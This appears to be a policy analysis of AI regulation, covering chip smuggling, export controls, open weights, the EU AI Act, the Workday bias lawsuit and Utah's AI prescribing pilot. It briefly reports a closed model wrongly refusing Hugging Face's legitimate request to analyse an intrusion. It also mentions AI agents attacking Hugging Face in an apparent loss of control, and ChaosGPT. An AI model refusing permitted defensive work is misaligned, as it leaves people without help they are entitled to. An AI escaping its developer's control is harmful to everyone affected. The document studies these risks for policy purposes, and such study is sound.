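On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over the company's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion, and he denied having lied (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and never knowingly supplied a smuggler. He blamed a long supply chain of computer makers and cloud companies, in which the culprit is "our customers' customers' customer" (The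 Korea Times (2026), *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in all its boxes. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything but was still investigating. The Justice Department is investigating too. A seller may learn little from such an inspection, because chips can sit in boxes for months before anybody installs them.

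Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and more recent evidence. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power.

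Trade records also suggest this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. If an eight-chip H100 server costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips.

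The controls still limit China's overall computing power fairly well, but they are bad at preventing any particular training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling would raise that to about 8%. Yet 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could finish the example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 105 days, and 10,000 is only 1.5% of the median smuggling estimate.

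Only a well-funded organisation can smuggle chips, because it needs front companies, middlemen and a building with enough electricity. The people involved also risk prison. Other options may be more attractive. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed remote access and intermediaries in other countries alongside smuggling (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also buys large numbers of advanced chips lawfully.

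Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that helps show where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill with support in both parties, would make exporters build some form of location check into advanced chips. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a say over sales to China and other rivals. Of the two measures, location checks would help a training regulator more, because they would apply to every buyer and could reveal an unregistered data centre. They would not cover chips that smugglers have already delivered.

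### After the weights are public

Most of these routes require continuing effort, since resellers need new accounts and smugglers need new shipments. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer, so open release weakens both market-access rules and development rules. A country can't withdraw the downloaded copy by restricting access to its market, and a training licence doesn't apply to the person fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than any licensing threshold.

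American export law largely accepts this. It exempts software that is already widely available, as the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable explains. The Biden administration's rule on weights exempted every published model. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The second exemption is logical, because guarding a model makes little sense if anybody can download a better one. But each new open release would have freed some closed models from control. Moonshot, for example, could have freed some American models by publishing Kimi K3.

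The chokepoints that Khawam recommends still offer some control after a model is published, because few people own enough chips to run the largest models. That control weakens as developers build smaller models with the same abilities.

The surest way to control model weights is to regulate the decision to publish them, which only the country of development can do. China may soon do so. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing is moving towards a tiered system. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. If that happens, the Chinese rule will do more to keep dangerous weights out of Europe and America than any import ban there could. But Beijing alone would decide which models to keep at home, and it might do so for commercial reasons as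 readily as for safety.

How long a rule on closed models remains useful depends on how far behind the open ones are. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier, and the Singapore Consensus put advanced open models several months behind. Cheung and Wang cite leading Chinese founders who think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can score well on benchmarks while its developer lacks the computers to serve many customers or run many experiments. For someone who wants to misuse a model, the gap in abilities matters more. If that gap is seven months, even a perfectly enforced licence for closed models delays public access to a dangerous skill by only that long.

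Restrictions on open models would also hurt defenders. While Hugging Face was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, it asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face instead did the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers.

### When one leak is enough

If a country bans a chatbot from its market for having sexual conversations with children, the ban might stop 90% of the children who would have used it. The other 10% would reach the chatbot through a VPN or find a copy of it. Each child the ban stops is one fewer victim, so it would still prevent most of the harm.

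If one group getting a dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, a rule has to stop every group that tries. Let b be the probability that the rule stops any given group, and n the number of groups that try. If the groups' outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − bⁿ.

| Groups that try | Rule stops each with 90% probability | Rule stops each with 99% probability |
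|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

If 20 groups try, a rule that stops nine attempts in ten will probably let at least one through. The risk could be higher than the table shows, because the groups' chances are not independent. Once somebody posts stolen weights online, all 20 groups can have them. The people a rule stops are also likely to be the least determined and least skilled, so stopping 90% of attempts may remove much less than 90% of the danger.

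A leaky rule can still help prevent catastrophes. The number of groups that would really try to cause mass death may be closer to one than to 20, in which case even the 90% rule would prevent most attempts. Getting the model is also only a first step. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but failed to kill anyone with the anthrax and botulinum toxin it tried to make. For a group like that, a weaker model, a smaller budget or a few more months of work could decide whether the plan succeeds.

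Delaying access to a model helps if defenders use the time to prepare. If a model carries a 20% chance of disaster each year from when the public can get it until defenders are ready, and defenders need 18 months to prepare, the total risk is about 28% when the model is available throughout. A rule that keeps it from the public for the first six of those months reduces the risk to 20%, even if everyone can get the model afterwards. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may buy time, but they can no longer determine who leads in AI. A government that only wants to prevent a disaster doesn't need export controls to determine who leads.

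The benefit disappears if nobody prepares. Six months may be enough to fix most of the software flaws a new model can find, if the companies responsible for the software get early access to the model. Preparing for an engineered epidemic takes years, because it means building vaccine factories and stockpiling protective equipment.

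## Which rules catch everyday harms and which catch catastrophes

Partly because one leak may be enough to cause a catastrophe, people often conclude that governments should regulate AI development to prevent catastrophes, and regulate sale and use to deal with everything else. This is roughly right, but some everyday harms begin during training, and some catastrophes depend on what a developer does after release.

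The table compares six harms. The sixth column shows whether strict rules in one country protect its residents when other countries have weak ones.

| Harm | Where the fault enters | Who can see it | Who can fix it | Reversible? | Protected from lax countries? | Most useful rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Training data or the employer's settings | Anyone who can compare many applicants | Software maker; employer in part | Mostly | Yes | Market-access and use |
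| Unsafe medical advice | Model, product or missing facts about the patient | Doctors who review cases | Product maker; doctor in single cases | Depends on the treatment | Mostly | Market-access and use |
| Chatbot that harms a child | Training and product design | Company, from its records; sometimes parents | Developer; app maker in part | Often not | Mostly | Market-access |
| Large-scale fraud | The fraudster's intention | Victims, banks, the model's host | Banks, police, the host | Sometimes | Partly | Use, plus duties on banks |
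| Help with a biological or cyber attack | Skills from training, then weak safeguards or open weights | Developer, in tests and on its own service | Developer, until it publishes the weights | Epidemic no, cyber damage partly | No | Development, plus control of access |
| Loss of control | Training, testing or internal use | Developer, if it monitors | Developer | Only if someone stops it early | No | Development |

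### Biased hiring under EU law

If a company trains hiring software on ten years of decisions by recruiters who preferred applicants under 40, the software may learn the same preference. An employer can add its own bias, for instance by marking down applicants with career gaps, which penalises people who have been ill. A single applicant can't tell that any of this happened, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants and knows their ages or medical histories.

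The EU AI Act classes software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Its employment rules cover recruitment, selection, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. The Act divides legal duties between the provider, which makes the software, and the deployer, which is usually the employer.

Before selling the software in the EU, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, and write technical documentation and instructions. It must design the software to keep logs and to let a person oversee and overrule it. The provider then declares that the software meets the requirements and registers it in an EU database. For hiring software, the provider assesses compliance itself, without an outside inspector. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the software and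 correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules.

The employer must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. The data it feeds into the software must be relevant and representative. It must tell workers and their representatives before using such software on them, and tell applicants that software is helping to decide about them. If the employer has reason to think the software threatens people's rights, it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the authorities.

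Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to the authorities. This applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, so a city council would have to assess its hiring software but a car factory would not. Uuk reports that the European Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

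These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under Article 111 of the Act, software already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to sell their software before the deadline and avoid major design changes afterwards. Discrimination is already illegal in the EU, but until the new duties start, applicants will often lack the records they need to prove it.

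The Omnibus also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This is useful because privacy law otherwise restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to find out whether software disadvantages particular groups.

### The case against Workday

An American lawsuit shows how hard it is to prove bias without good records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs (HR Dive, 2026). The plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications.

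Workday also argues that employers make the decisions and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because it was plausible that customers had delegated rejecting and selecting candidates to Workday. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that this could make the company their agent and therefore liable. Workday is the right place to look for a fault in the software itself, because none of its more than 11,500 customers can retrain its models.

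In March 2026 Lin ruled that older applicants could sue over practices that put them at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In June she rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law could not protect people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. She reasoned that Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). She remarked that Workday's apparent argument would subject it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. If her ruling stands, California law could protect an applicant in Ohio because the software's maker is based in California.

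No court has decided whether the software is biased. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent potentially millions more applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the existing group and reject the larger proposed ones. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

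Workday's filings show why the evidence is hard to interpret. The company says that different firms built the disputed features and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any claim that a rejection proves the software was responsible, but it doesn't show that the software is fair, because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing.

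The EU's duties to keep logs and inform applicants would show whether an employer used the software on a particular person, which Workday disputes for most of the 15,000. Lawsuits would still be slow, but a court can award compensation to an applicant who missed out on a job years ago, and the employer can't escape the law by using software from a country with weaker rules.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

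Unsafe medical advice is easier to find because a doctor can check individual cases. In October 2026 the Utah company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatment to adults. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes. Supervision loosens in three stages (Leib, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

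| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Not stated |

The company needs the state's written approval to reach the next stage. It must also meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

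These targets can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If *n* patients have no serious adverse event, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 100 patients are treated without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients the limit falls to about 0.6%, which would still allow 300 serious events among 50,000 later patients. The real rate for acne treatment is probably much lower, which is a good reason to start with acne. The same 500 patients would be weak evidence of safety for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

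The monthly sample could also miss rare mistakes. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were dangerous, a random 10% sample would include none of the five about 59% of the time. Patients who noticed a side effect could still alert a physician to the mistake. The earlier results also might not hold after a software update, so the state should require a new round of full review after any substantial change.

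Utah's Office of AI Policy and the agency that oversees an industry can agree to adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Nolla therefore needed permission for a particular use, and none of the conditions Leib lists concerns the model's training. That makes sense here, because physicians can judge a prescription without knowing how the software produced it.

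Not all doctors trust Utah's approach. In January 2026 the state let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A use rule lets a government draw on local professionals, but only if it consults them early enough.

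Pharmacies give people in Utah some protection from weaker rules elsewhere. A foreign chatbot can recommend a prescription drug, but a pharmacist in Utah won't supply it without a valid prescription. No similar check stops the chatbot from telling someone with chest pains to stay at home.

### Children and fraud

No doctor reviews a child's conversations with a chatbot. The company has records of them, but parents may not learn that something is wrong until the child has been harmed. As with the tutoring app, filters and age checks may not be enough if the model itself tends to flatter users or encourage dangerous ideas.

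Telling users that they are talking to a machine isn't enough to protect them. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, points to suicides and a murder linked to chatbots that were clearly labelled as artificial. It also notes that OpenAI has argued in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm is misuse for which the company isn't responsible. The EU AI Act requires companies to manage "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but leaves room for argument about what that covers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will be suicidal teenagers.

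Utah's December 2024 agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers, requires the company to have a procedure for passing severe cases to trusted adults and gives it 30 days to correct the app if it provides therapy that requires a professional licence (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*). Thirty days is reasonable for a breach of licensing rules, but a country should be able to suspend a chatbot at once if it encourages children to hurt themselves. For the family, this harm can be as permanent as any catastrophe, but a market-access rule can prevent most cases even if some children get round it.

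Fraud is harder to keep out. A gang abroad can use an open-weight model to write thousands of convincing messages in Danish and send them to people in Denmark. The gang is already breaking Danish law, but the Danish police can't arrest its members without help from another government. A gang that already lies about who it is will also ignore a duty to label AI-generated messages.

Denmark can instead regulate companies that the fraudsters need, such as banks and telephone networks. In October 2024 Britain began requiring payment companies to refund most fraud victims tricked into sending money within the country, normally up to £85,000. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers, whichever model wrote the message. Refunds also make the harm partly reversible for the victim, although the fraudster may keep the money. A good rule for banks would probably do more to reduce this harm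 than a training licence or a condition of sale.

### An attack from outside the market

A French hiring law works because the employer is in France, but an engineered epidemic can reach France even if the attacker, the model and its developer are all on another continent.

The EU has about 5.5% of the world's people. If potential attackers were spread evenly across the world's population, a sales ban that worked perfectly inside the EU would stop only that share of them from using the model. The rest could still use it abroad, and some could attack Europe. Attackers aren't spread evenly, but many cybercriminals already attack from countries that won't prosecute them. Europe could still reduce the damage by protecting hospital computers and preparing for epidemics.

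A market-access rule protects against such attacks only if it changes what the developer does everywhere, and even that may not be enough. Suppose five companies make models that could help someone build a pathogen. Four sell in Europe and remove the dangerous ability from their models. The fifth sells only at home and leaves it in. An attacker will use the fifth company's model, so the changes to the other four may do little to make Europe safer.

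Development rules have the same weakness if only one country adopts them. An American licence could make every American model safer, but it would not bind a laboratory in Beijing that trained on its own computers. Such a licence is better suited to catastrophes than deployment rules because it protects foreigners as well as Americans and applies whether or not the developer wants to sell anywhere. All countries with capable developers would need similar rules to cover every dangerous model.

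European officials are pursuing an international agreement partly for this reason. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again. According to Uuk, she says Brussels is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter that called for more checks on developers' reports also asks EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Any such body would need both the United States and China to cooperate, since Europe can't supervise their laboratories.

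### The AI Act and malicious use

Real Instituto Elcano examined how well the EU AI Act covers nine kinds of deliberate misuse. It found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression, where the Act bans practices such as social scoring. Four had partial or indirect coverage: disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyberattacks. The other four had no direct coverage: biological and chemical weapons, AI systems deliberately set loose with destructive goals, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power.

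Much of this was intentional. Fraud, hacking and biological attacks were crimes before AI, and lawmakers didn't want to ban them twice. The exemptions for military and private use were also deliberate, and Elcano accepts that monitoring every private user would require mass surveillance. But it argues that AI makes crime easier and more tempting, so the threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent.

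The analysis underrates how well the Act addresses catastrophic misuse. It treats the duties on models with systemic risk as covering biological weapons only incidentally, but Recital 110, which describes the risks those duties address, specifically mentions biological weapons, offensive cyber abilities and loss of control. A ban on using AI would hardly deter a terrorist who already faces life in prison, but a duty that makes the developer remove a dangerous ability, or block requests for it, could stop the terrorist from getting the model's help.

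One of Elcano's criticisms is also out of date. Elcano objected that the Act had no specific rules on AI-made intimate images of people who hadn't consented, or on AI-made child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus banned AI systems that generate either, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Both bans cover sale as well as use, so officials can act against a system's maker without first finding each user.

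Elcano is more persuasive about countries that copy the AI Act. European prosecutors can rely on separate laws against cyberattacks and abusive images, and regulators have the Digital Services Act. A country that adopted only the AI Act would lack these other laws to cover its gaps. It would also lack Europe's market, so developers would have less reason to comply with the duties it imposed.

Elcano's category of deliberately destructive systems covers only part of the loss-of-control problem. Its example is ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The danger in that case came from the user, so rules on access could help. But rules on access come too late when an accidental loss of control involves a model that its developer hasn't released, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

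### When the usual division fails

Bias from training data appears to be an everyday harm that needs a development rule, since often only the software's maker can remove it. As a condition of sale, the EU requires providers to check their training data, wherever they trained the software.

If the provider refuses, the EU can keep the software off its market and forbid employers to use it. That fully protects applicants for jobs in Europe, although the same software may go on rejecting people elsewhere. Kenya could do the same, even though its market is too small to make a large company retrain a model. Kenyan employers would lose a convenient tool, but the software wouldn't harm applicants there. Governments can therefore protect applicants from a biased model without licensing its training, but they need a rule about training that applies when the product goes on sale, and authorities able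 to test whether the company has complied.

Catastrophic misuse is a more serious exception, because a safe training process doesn't guarantee a safe release. Anthropic's public Fable and the less restricted Mythos share one underlying model, so a licence that covered only training could not have distinguished them. A developer could also obtain a training licence and later weaken the safeguards to please its customers.

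Governments therefore need rules that continue after release, covering who may use a model's most dangerous abilities, how the developer watches for misuse, and when it must close an account or withdraw the model. These are deployment rules, but a market country can't rely on applying them only at home. If Spain makes a developer check its Spanish customers, an attacker can sign up in a country that requires no checks. The developer's own government can require checks on customers everywhere. For catastrophic misuse, whether a government can make the developer obey a rule worldwide often matters more than whether the rule concerns training or release.

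Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can impose checks on every user. Governments can still make other parts of an attack harder. For example, they can require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and refuse orders that match dangerous pathogens. This screening applies whichever model an attacker used to plan the work, but the attacker may be able to order from a company in a country that doesn't require it.
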